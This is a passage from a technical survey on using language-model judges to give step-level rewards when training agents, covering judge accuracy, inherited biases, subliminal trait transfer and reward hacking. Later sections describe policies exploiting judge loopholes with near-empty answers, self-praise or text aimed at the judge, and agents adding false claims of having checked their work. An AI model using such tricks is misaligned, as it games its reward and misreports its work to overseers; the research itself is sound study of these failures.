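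All three studies concern rewards for final answers, and Zhu and Kang leave step rewards to future work. Errors in step labels could do less damage because the agent still receives the outcome reward, or more because a teacher that misjudges a common step will repeat the error many times in one attempt. The formula for J applies to steps as long as each label affects only its own step, but nobody has shown that errors in step labels cause losses similar to those measured for final answers.

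### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better agent

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can get a better agent by choosing the more accurate teacher. They used medical and scientific questions with no single correct answer, and a judge scored each response against a list of criteria. They then used GRPO to train policies with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on those scores. They measured the judges' accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models, so the "correct" labels are themselves model judgments.

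One study compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings, but they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Most of the gains were small, and the largest was from 0.557 to 0.589 on a scientific test.

This is probably because ratings produced fewer ties. If a judge correctly marks all eight responses in a group as meeting a criterion, that criterion has no effect on the update. A less accurate rating can still separate a good response from a slightly better one. The same applies when the trainer compares steps, which is a reason to check how often the teacher gives every step in a group the same label.

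More accurate judges were sometimes also more useful for training. The judge that gave its verdict before its written critique was the most accurate in five of eight settings and trained the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter judge with the 20-billion-parameter one also improved seven of eight scores, by 0.001 to 0.032, when both gave true-or-false verdicts.

Studies of agents provide some evidence too. In *TRIAGE*, training with a judge whose reasoning was turned off produced a worse agent than training without a judge, whereas a larger critic in *CriticSearch* brought no clear improvement. A very inaccurate teacher seems to do harm, but a small difference in accuracy is a poor guide to which of two teachers will train the better agent. A short training run with each is a better test if the developer has the budget for it.

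### Measuring a teacher

The sample of steps should come from the agent the developer is about to train, at its current level of skill. Published benchmarks use other agents and tasks, and inserted mistakes may be easier to detect than real ones. If a cold start is planned, the developer should sample the steps afterwards, since it changes how the agent writes and acts.

Before anyone labels a step, the developer needs to decide what counts as good, neutral and bad, and whether a mistake affects the labels of later steps. The annotators should read enough of the attempt to judge each step but not see the teacher's labels. Having two people label part of the sample separately shows how much of the disagreement with the teacher comes from unclear definitions.

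Continuations are an unreliable substitute for human labels. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) labelled a step in a mathematical solution as correct if any continuation from it reached the right answer. These labels matched human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. One cause is that a model can recover from a mistake, so a wrong step may still lead to a correct answer.

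The teacher then labels the same steps with the exact prompt and settings planned for training. The software that runs the model should also be the same. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the software, the judge detected 20–26% of faults that left the reply unchanged, down from 34–76%.

The developer can now count how often each human label received each teacher label. Here is an invented result for 300 steps:

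| Human label | Teacher: +1 | Teacher: 0 | Teacher: −1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (120 steps) | 108 | 6 | 6 | +0.85 |
| Neutral (60 steps) | 42 | 12 | 6 | +0.60 |
| Bad (120 steps) | 48 | 12 | 60 | −0.10 |

If only +1 counts as acceptance, TPR is 108/120 = 0.9 and FPR is 48/120 = 0.4, so J is again 0.5. But the table shows a problem that J doesn't measure: neutral steps earn 0.18 more than the average reward of +0.42 over all 300 steps, so training would make them more common. With a perfect teacher, the overall average would be zero and training would not favor or discourage neutral steps. The developer could fix this by clarifying the teacher's definition of a neutral step, or by rewarding only steps that complete a subgoal, which models recognize more reliably.

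The estimate of J has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{n_{\text{good}}} + \frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n_{\text{bad}}}}$$

where the n's are the numbers of good and bad steps in the sample. For this table it is 0.05, which gives a 95% range of about 0.40 to 0.60. With 180 good steps and only 20 bad ones, the range would be about 0.28 to 0.72, even though the sample has 200 steps. The true range is wider still when many steps come from the same attempt, because errors within an attempt tend to go together. It is therefore better to take a few steps from each of many attempts.

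Bad steps are easiest to find in failed attempts. In *AgentProcessBench*, 32% to 65% of the steps in failed attempts were bad, depending on the type of task, compared with 4% to 14% in successful ones. The sample still needs steps from both, since a teacher may make different errors when an attempt succeeds. If the developer oversamples failed attempts, they need to reweight the average reward to match the mix of steps that the agent produces.

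If the range for J includes zero, there is no good evidence that the step rewards will help, and more training won't solve the problem. The developer should change the teacher's instructions, show it more of the attempt, or try another model, and then test the new version on steps that weren't used to choose it. A clearly positive J justifies a trial run, but it applies only to the agent as it was when the developer drew the sample. As the agent improves, its remaining mistakes may become harder for the teacher to recognize, so the developer should repeat the measurement during training.

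## How the teacher's biases pass into the trained agent

A teacher can judge most steps correctly and still train the agent out of a useful habit, if its errors fall mainly on one kind of step. Suppose 10% of an agent's steps are checks, such as listing a folder's contents before deleting it, and half the steps of each kind are good. The teacher accepts them at these rates:

| Kind of step | Share of all steps | Good steps accepted | Bad steps accepted | J |
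|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions | 90% | 90% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Checks | 10% | 30% | 50% | −0.2 |
| All steps | 100% | 84% | 32% | 0.52 |

J is the acceptance rate for good steps minus the rate for bad ones. The overall J is the weighted average of the J values for the two kinds of step only because both kinds contain the same share of good steps. A teacher could plausibly have a negative J for checks. A useful check often comes late, when the agent already seems to have what it needs, so it looks like a repeat, while a pointless check at the start looks like exploration.

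A developer who measured only the overall J would see 0.52 and start training. After the trainer subtracts the average reward of 0.58, a good ordinary action gets +0.32 and a bad one gets −0.28, but a useful check gets −0.28 and a useless one gets −0.08. Training therefore discourages all checks, and it discourages useful checks more than useless ones.

Measuring J separately for each kind of step takes more labels. A sample of 300 steps would contain about 30 checks, so the 95% range for their J would be roughly −0.54 to +0.14. Narrowing that range to ±0.1 would take about 180 good checks and 180 bad ones. The developer would also have to think of treating checks as a separate kind of step before looking for the problem.

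### Twelve verdicts that removed a category

In the fullest experiment on inherited errors, Yue and Vance (2026, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. They ran GRPO 814 times, usually for 120 training steps on 750 questions, and tested each model on about 750 others.

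Most of the judges were open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. They read the question and the answer, without a reference answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. When the Qwen judge accepted everything above 0.5, it rewarded many wrong answers, and the students learned to answer nearly every question. So Yue and Vance raised the thresholds. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers.

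The judges rejected many answers that they rated as probably correct. For example, the Qwen judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but it only accepted answers above 0.98. In a separate test on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the Qwen judge could answer most of the questions on which it had rejected a right answer.

The strict Qwen judge rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states especially often. One training set had 17 questions about these capitals. Llama answered 12 correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly, none of which had appeared in training. It still answered almost every question about the capital of a present-day state.

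The update for a single group of attempts shows how the teacher's bias can pass to the student. Suppose seven of eight attempts answer "Rome" and the judge rejects all seven, while the eighth says "I don't know". The refusal gets an advantage of +2.65 and each "Rome" gets −0.38, so the student learns to refuse this question. It can also recognize from the wording that the question is about a former state, so it can give the same response to other questions about former states.

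Yue and Vance tested whether those verdicts were the cause by replacing the judge with a fixed list of its rejections. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers about former states. The table gives the share of unseen former-state capitals that each student had known before training and refused afterwards.

| Source of the other verdicts | Rejected out of twelve | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
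|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral judge, strictest setting | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| Mistral judge, strictest setting | 4 | 85% | 41% |
| Mistral judge, strictest setting | 8 | 91% | 81% |
| Mistral judge, strictest setting | 12 | 97% | 76% |
| Qwen judge, as lenient as the answer key | 0 | 5% | not tested |
| Qwen judge, as lenient as the answer key | 12 | 90% | not tested |

Each figure is an average of two or three runs. In the lenient setting, the refusal rates for the capitals were 0%, 1% and 13% in the three runs with all twelve answers accepted, and 79%, 93% and 100% in the three with all twelve rejected. These ranges are far enough apart that the small number of runs matters little.

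The lenient result is more worrying because a developer monitoring the usual measurements, accuracy and refusal rate, could easily miss that the model had stopped answering nearly a whole category of questions. The students refused 8% of new questions overall when the grader accepted the twelve answers and 6% when it rejected them. Their average reward, recalculated with the answer key, fell only from 74.1 to 71.4 out of 100.

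Part of the loss under the strict judges comes from strictness alone, which made the students refuse more questions. When a grader rejected correct answers at random, often enough that its students refused about as many questions overall as the strict judges' students, Llama lost 50% of its former-state capitals and Qwen lost 19%. Under the four main judges, Llama lost 89–98% and Qwen lost 53–82%, because the judges' errors determined which questions the students refused.

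The effect extended beyond capitals. Yue and Vance also tested 2,569 new questions from the same source, of the form "In what country is X?" After training with the strict judges, Llama refused 83% of the questions it had reliably answered before. It refused 42% after training with random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

### How the student went further than the judge

The strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The students it trained refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. The judge was harsher on former states, and the students turned this into something close to a rule of refusing questions about them. Across the four judges, Llama refused to name 62–95% of the former-state capitals that the judge training it would have accepted.

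The same process can weaken a bias. At the more lenient setting, the OLMo judge rejected 44% of Llama's correct answers to questions about former states, but the students refused only 7% of those questions. Llama's refusal rate for a category tended to move toward zero if the judge rejected less than half of the correct answers in it, and toward 100% if the judge rejected more than half.

The reward probably explains much of this. Answering yields a higher expected reward than refusing only if the judge accepts the answer more than half the time. The student cannot consult the judge on a new question, so if it recognizes the category but cannot predict individual verdicts, it does best by treating every question in that category the same way. However, Yue and Vance found that a simple rule based on expected reward did not predict the differences between judges. The Qwen student also followed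 the pattern less closely. Its refusal rate for former states was below the judge's rejection rate in seven of eight comparisons.

The students could still produce the right answers. When Yue and Vance prevented them from writing "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the former-state questions it had refused under the strict judges, and Qwen for 90%. A test that forces the model to answer would therefore not detect the damage, because training had changed which questions the model tries to answer.

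### Why a vote among judges did not help

A majority vote, an obvious way to remove one judge's peculiarities, did no better than single judges when Yue and Vance tried it. They combined five judges and set the judges' thresholds so that the vote also accepted 35% of answers. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers about former states, depending on the student. Qwen then refused to name 85% of the unseen former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused to name 95%.

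The vote failed because the judges made the same mistakes. In the dataset that contained the capitals, when one of the four main judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. If the judges had made errors independently at the same rates, this would have happened about 45–64% of the time. Their errors were not independent even though the judges came from four different developers.

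The vote distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately than any single judge. Its AUROC, the chance of ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one, was 0.96 on Qwen's answers, compared with 0.90–0.94 for single judges, and 0.90 on Llama's answers, compared with 0.82–0.87. Better ranking did not help while the vote still had to reject almost two thirds of all answers.

A looser vote might do better. Yue and Vance relaxed the vote until it rewarded as many wrong answers as single judges did at a 50% acceptance rate. It then rejected two of the twelve answers for one student and four for the other, while the single judges rejected four to eight. Yue and Vance did not train a model with the looser vote, so its effect on refusals is unknown.

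### What spread to new questions and what did not

Yue and Vance also compared how far different errors spread. They divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions, so a ratio of 0 means the error affected only the training questions and 1 means it affected new questions just as much.

| What the grader did | Share that spread |
|---|---|
| Rewarded wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary code | 0.01 |
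| Rewarded wrong answers that other judges rejected | 0.09 |
| Rejected right answers, as strict judges did on their own | 0.17–0.27 |
| Rewarded long answers even when they were wrong | 0.67 |
| Rejected most right answers to eight types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

A teacher's error carries over to new questions when it follows a pattern that the student can recognize in the question or in its own answer. If the teacher rewards one wrong date, the student learns that date, which is of no use on other questions. A preference for long answers can apply to any question, and students showed it on new questions in all eight runs that rewarded length.

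The same limit applies to correct judgments. Yue and Vance trained students with three different graders: the answer key, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a judge that could read the reference answer. They compared each student with its untrained version, which they sampled 32 times per question and made to refuse the questions where its samples disagreed most. No group of trained students clearly beat the untrained versions using this rule. On new questions, the graders' knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred.

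This is a reason not to expect rewards alone to pass a strong teacher's knowledge to the agent. It does not apply to a teacher that writes corrections or supplies token probabilities, because those can introduce new content.

Inherited preferences are not always harmful. Students trained with the OLMo judge began to answer one set of questions in full sentences, and about a third of the answers that Llama used to get wrong came out right. Yue and Vance attribute the improvement to the form of the answer. (Some of the corrections may reflect generous scoring by the model that audited the answers.)

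Student models memorized wrongly rewarded answers mainly when training repeated the same questions, but they inherited a judge's rejections after a single pass through the data. Using each task only once would therefore reduce memorized mistakes but would not prevent a bias against a whole category.

### What carries over to an agent's steps

The students gave short answers from memory, without tools or a sequence of actions. Each answer received a single verdict, and there was no outcome reward to counterbalance the judge. Yue and Vance also limited how far the students could move from their original weights. When they loosened this limit, between 22% and 94% of the answers to new questions changed, so even the finding that students keep their knowledge may not hold in other training runs. The effect was weaker in smaller students.

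A teacher's errors also have to fall in a recognizable category. Yue and Vance tried to set up a second experiment, on harmless and harmful requests, but the judges' mistaken rejections were spread too evenly across the categories to test this. Agent teachers have made both repeated and scattered errors. As an example of repeated errors, the judge in the *TRIAGE* audit mislabeled all five walks to a required place.

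The basic mechanism should also apply to step rewards, because the trainer still makes approved behavior more likely and many kinds of step are recognizable from their commands. An agent also repeats the same kind of step within an attempt, so it may receive far more verdicts on that kind than the twelve that mattered here. Any estimate of how many verdicts it would take to remove a habit from an agent is a guess. The outcome reward could slow or stop the removal, depending on how often the habit affects success.

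An agent might have the task of deleting old drafts from folders. Listing a folder's contents first sometimes reveals a file that it must keep, but the teacher marks this check as wasted effort. The trainer then subtracts 0.1 from that step's advantage, as *TRIAGE* does on ALFWorld for a step labeled regression.

If the check raises the chance of success by q, it raises the expected outcome advantage by roughly q/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome rewards. Training favors the check only if

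$$\frac{q}{\sigma} > 0.1$$

At a success rate of 90%, σ is 0.3, so the agent would keep the check only if it saves more than 3% of attempts. It would keep a check that saves 5% and gradually drop one that saves 2%.

Skipping the listing before a deletion would lower the success rate on the training tasks by only two percentage points, which a developer might attribute to ordinary variation between runs. Attempts would also get shorter, so the agent would look more efficient. On shared folders, however, the listing would prevent failure in one attempt in five. If the agent has learned to skip it whenever it deletes something and is then deployed on such folders, its success rate there will be 20 percentage points lower than if it had kept the check.

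This can happen without the agent finding a loophole, because it can learn exactly what the teacher rewards through steps that would seem reasonable to anyone reading the record. The results on former states suggest that the agent could still perform the check if told to, but nobody has tested this for a habit lost through step rewards.

### Judges that favor related models

A teacher may also prefer text that resembles its own. This can happen when a developer uses the same model to write the cold-start data and to judge the agent. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a similar arrangement in evaluation. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained separate students on each model's answers, and then used the same three models to judge the students against each other.

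Li and colleagues' score measures how much a judge favors its own student. For example, if GPT-4o picks its own student as the winner in 60% of comparisons and Gemini picks that same student in 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over the two students in a pair.

For Mistral-7B students, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama. Using the same model for both jobs therefore does not always produce a measurable bias. Students based on Qwen-2.5-14B showed the same pattern.

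In the GPT-4o and Gemini case, the bias weakened as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the data:

| Relation between the writer of the data and the judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges seem to have responded to style without recognizing where it came from. They did little better than chance when asked to identify their students' answers, but a small classifier told the answers of three students apart 82.4% of the time. In a later test, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. The judges showed the least bias on mathematical questions, which have definite answers.

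The score also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% when students imitated the models' text and 5.2% when the models only chose the better of two responses. This comparison covers one pair of models, but it suggests that a teacher passes on more of its style through cold-start text than through its judgments.

Li and colleagues measured bias in evaluation and did not use the scores as rewards. Under GRPO, a preference for the teacher's style would affect training only if some attempts resembled the teacher's style more than others. This is likely after a cold start, and the reward could then keep the agent close to the teacher's phrasing even where another phrasing worked better. The more immediate risk is in evaluation, where scores from a judge in the teacher's model family may show progress that does not appear in an independent test.

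### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A teacher's style is visible in the text, but a trait can also pass to the student through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. This is called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard anything other than numbers and train a student to imitate what remains. The student may then say "cat" when asked for its favorite animal.

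If this happened in agent training, a developer could not remove a teacher's trait by reading the cold-start data and deleting suspicious examples. The original explanation applies only if the teacher and student start from the same weights. In that case, a small change that makes the student imitate the numbers also moves it toward the teacher's other behavior. This condition holds when the teacher is a prompted or fine-tuned copy of the agent's own base model, as in self-distillation, but normally does not hold when the teacher is a larger model.

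Later work found the effect fragile in open models. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, determined by a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. In one experiment, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1.

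These limits are only partly reassuring for agents, because developers often train them with LoRA and deploy them with the same system prompt. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation covers those results, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service trains the models.

Biases can also pass between different model families, though perhaps through a different mechanism. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that Draganov and colleagues transferred biases across families using a dataset of concise answers, and that none of their defenses reliably detected the biases in the data. Choosing a teacher from a different family than the student therefore does not make the teacher's text safe to imitate.

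*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that five tokens per example carried about 70% of the measured difference between biased and neutral teachers. Removing such tokens may not be enough to keep the bias from being passed on. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) excluded from each example the first token on which the teacher differed from the untrained student. This weakened the trait, but its measured strength still rose from 1.1 with 10,000 examples to 7.1 with 60,000.

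On-policy distillation may pass on traits more efficiently than fixed text. *Distill to Detect* (2026) reports that a student picked up a bias from far fewer examples when the teacher supplied token probabilities for the student's own outputs. More data would not correct the teacher's errors. Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, prove that in some cases training the student to match the teacher directly leaves it permanently worse than the best achievable student, even when the teacher is better than every possible student.

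A judge's scores can pass on a trait even when the teacher writes none of the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen model write lists of numbers. A copy of the model, which had been told to love a particular animal, then chose among the lists. Training the neutral model on those choices shifted its preferences toward that animal, clearly for cats and lions but only weakly for pandas.

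Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar result with GRPO in students with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They compared pairs of runs whose judges preferred different animals. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, text and animals, two failed an initial check and 17 showed statistically reliable transfer. A typical effect changed the relative probability of the two animal names by about 7%, and in several combinations the students showed no measurable change in which animals they named. With judges from the other model family, they detected no transfer.

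Both experiments scored a text mainly by the probability the judge assigned to it, rather than by asking the judge for a verdict, so they are closer to on-policy distillation than to training with a teacher that labels steps as good or bad. A written verdict carries less information about the judge's token probabilities, so I expect it to pass on hidden traits more weakly. With verdicts, I expect the larger risk to be a visible bias against a kind of step.

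## How the agent learns to exploit the teacher's errors

An agent inherits a bias from the teacher's verdicts on its ordinary behavior, as the students in Yue and Vance's study did when judges rejected their correct answers about former states. It can also discover by chance a behavior that it almost never showed before training and that the teacher rewards by mistake. Training then makes the behavior more common, so it earns the undeserved reward more often and is reinforced further. This is called reward hacking, and it doesn't require any intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scored above average.

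An exploited error is harder to find in advance than an inherited one. People can detect an inherited bias by labeling enough of the agent's current steps, but those steps may not include the behavior that the agent will later use to exploit an error. If that behavior occurs in one step out of 5,000, a sample of 300 steps has only a 6% chance of containing it.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for response y to task x as

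$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here r_true is the score the response deserves, B is the effect of the judge's systematic preferences, and ε is random error. The paper defines reward hacking as a rise in the average of B during training while the average of r_true stays level or falls.

The trainer receives only the total reward, so it can't separate true quality from the teacher's bias. Random errors largely cancel out over many updates, but bias doesn't. On average, updates therefore increase r_true + B, through whichever term the policy can raise more easily. Early in training, that may be r_true. Once quality becomes hard to improve, bias may account for most of the remaining difference in reward between attempts in a group. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which then magnifies that difference, however small it is.

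Selection by score can have this effect even without reinforcement learning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions and the software kept the version that agreed best with reference ratings. One rewrite replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 for every item. These scores were closer to the reference ratings than the judge's own had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken instructions. Developers therefore have to test the software around the teacher as well as the teacher itself.

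### Planting a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody can observe true quality directly, so Wang and colleagues introduced one known bias at a time. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and medical questions (HealthBench). One judge scored each response, and a second judge added 0.5 if it detected a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise, or a fixed layout. They used the first judge's score as the measure of quality, although that judge presumably has its own biases.

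In six of the eight runs, the combined score kept rising while the first judge's score leveled off or fell. The last two columns show results on a benchmark for the same kind of task, with and without the planted bias.

| Rewarded feature | Training tasks | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Score with bias | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | medical | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
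| Certain words | medical | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Self-praise | medical | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| Certain words | instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Fixed layout | instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Self-praise | instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses. On both kinds of task, hacking began later when the ratio was lower, plausibly because a feature that often accompanies good responses is reinforced along with them, while one that accompanies bad responses is held back by their lower scores. With three runs per kind of task, this evidence is only suggestive. No hacking occurred in the two runs that rewarded blessings in instruction tasks and the fixed layout in medical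 answers, perhaps because the model hardly ever produced those features there.

Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. It left the model scoring lower than before training, when it scored 42.8 on the medical benchmark and 31.7 on the instruction benchmark. A trial run of 300 steps would have shown no sign of either drop. A benchmark scored by another model might also have missed the damage. On one such test, Arena-Hard, the self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a planted bias.

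Once hacking began, its speed depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. Qwen3-4B produced the fixed layout 66% of the time when Wang and colleagues asked for it, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In training, the layout took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, and changing the size of the bonus made little difference.

### Loopholes in existing judges

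In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered a naturally occurring loophole when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the correct one. Yet it accepted the policy's responses even as they shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained little more than a phrase announcing that a solution would follow.

They then tried ten nearly empty responses, such as punctuation marks and introductory phrases, on five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of them on average, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and o1 6.0%. Larger judges were not reliably safer, since Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 12.6%. Voting did not reliably help either. When each judge reasoned first and the majority of its five verdicts decided the result, the rate fell to 50.9% for the 72B model but rose to 40.4% for the 7B model.

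Zhao and colleagues almost eliminated these errors by training a 7B judge on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 answers cut off after the first sentence, which they labeled as wrong. This judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses. A judge trained on the ordinary examples alone accepted 1.1%, so most of the protection came from training the model as a judge. The added examples mainly lowered the worst-case acceptance rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

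### Predicting which loophole the policy will find

A loophole has no effect on training unless the policy produces the behavior that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions into a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

Exposure is the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per training step for a given pattern. It equals N × p × FPR, where N is the number of responses per step, p is how often the policy produces the pattern before training, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy produces 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2. A pattern produced 2% of the time and accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, so the policy should exploit it first, even though the judge rejects it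 more often.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, seven judges and 14 kinds of worthless answer, including gibberish, unsupported claims of correctness and text made to look like instructions to the judge. The untrained policy wrote such answers only 19 times in about 175,000 responses, so the researchers mixed examples into a round of supervised imitation before GRPO.

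The policy exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. Exposure correctly predicted which loophole it would exploit first in all 12, while the judge's acceptance rate alone did so in six and the policy's habits alone in two. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation took hold. In these runs, exploitation never took hold for a loophole with an exposure below 1.92.

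Blocking a single loophole delayed the exploitation only briefly. In two follow-up runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different pattern, 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

All 12 cases occurred on problems that the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and none on easy problems. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted response gets an advantage of

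$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of responses and 0.7 when it accepts 64%. A worthless answer that the judge accepts therefore has a much larger effect when real successes are rare. Developers usually add a teacher to agent training because successes are rare, so they are most likely to want one where exploitation is most rewarding.

The control runs without planted examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps, so it is unclear how often a small policy would find these loopholes by itself. In six further runs, worthless answers made up only 3% to 3.8% of the imitation data, and the policy still exploited them every time. This is a reason to search cold-start data for steps that contain no real work. However, exposure can rank only the patterns that someone has thought to test, and a larger policy may find others.

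### Whether a stronger judge slows exploitation

One view is that exploitation depends on the gap in ability between judge and policy. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, cites a study by Kenton and colleagues that found hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. The alternative is that the judge's own ability matters most, whatever policy it scores. Haosen Wang compared these accounts in 12 combinations of policy and judge on school mathematics problems. (Claude Opus 5.5 ran the experiments and wrote the manuscript under his direction.)

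The judges graded each solution yes or no, without access to a correct answer. The table shows how a 0.5-billion-parameter policy changed over 150 training steps, measured on problems it had not trained on.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
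| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

Rewarding correct answers directly did not clearly improve this small policy either, so the judges may not be why it failed to improve, though they probably caused the large declines. For a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while no judge raised it by more than 3.7 points on average.

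The agent exploited some judges more than others. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training accepted fewer wrong answers later. Within each model family, the larger judge did better, but size was a poor predictor across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters performed differently despite their similar size.

It is less clear what determined how quickly the policies learned to exploit their judges. The 3B Qwen judge exceeded its 0.5B policy in size and measured skill by more than the 7B judge exceeded its 1.5B policy. If a larger gap slowed exploitation, the 0.5B policy should have taken at least as long to reach the main exploitation threshold, but it got there 3.5 times sooner. A second pair of combinations showed the same pattern. This is evidence against the gap account, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the two accounts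 statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so Kenton and colleagues' claim about weaker judges remains largely untested here.

A more accurate judge can be exploited more often. One of Lyu and colleagues' judges was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that this judge was trained from was 93.3% accurate, and the policy exploited it in one of three. These results are compatible with Haosen Wang's because the exploits differed. Wang's policies wrote fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong final sum, and an accuracy test includes many answers like that. Lyu and colleagues' policies wrote text that hardly ever appears in such a test, so a developer needs to measure the judge's errors on both kinds of text.

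### What changes when the teacher scores every step

These experiments rewarded whole responses, so applying their results to an agent's individual steps is an inference. The clearest difference is that scoring each step gives the agent more chances to find the teacher's errors. Suppose a habit appears once in 1,000 scored texts and the teacher wrongly approves it 60% of the time. In a round of 128 attempts, the teacher would reward the habit about 0.08 times on average if it scored each attempt once, but 3.8 times if it scored 50 steps in each. Lyu and colleagues' threshold of 1.92 does not carry over, because a single step reward usually has less weight than an outcome reward.

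The teacher may also reward claims that the environment never checks. At step 3 of the mug task, the agent could write that it has reread the instructions and confirmed that it is taking the right object, and then take the cup. The game receives only the command. A teacher that reads the text might reward the agent for checking carefully and treat the claim as true when judging later steps.

An agent's false claims that it has checked its work can be harder to notice than a worthless answer. Replacing the solution to a mathematics problem with an empty phrase makes the answer wrong, but an agent can add such claims to every step and still complete the task, so the outcome reward doesn't discourage them. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to collect step rewards by padding its solutions with text that contributed nothing.

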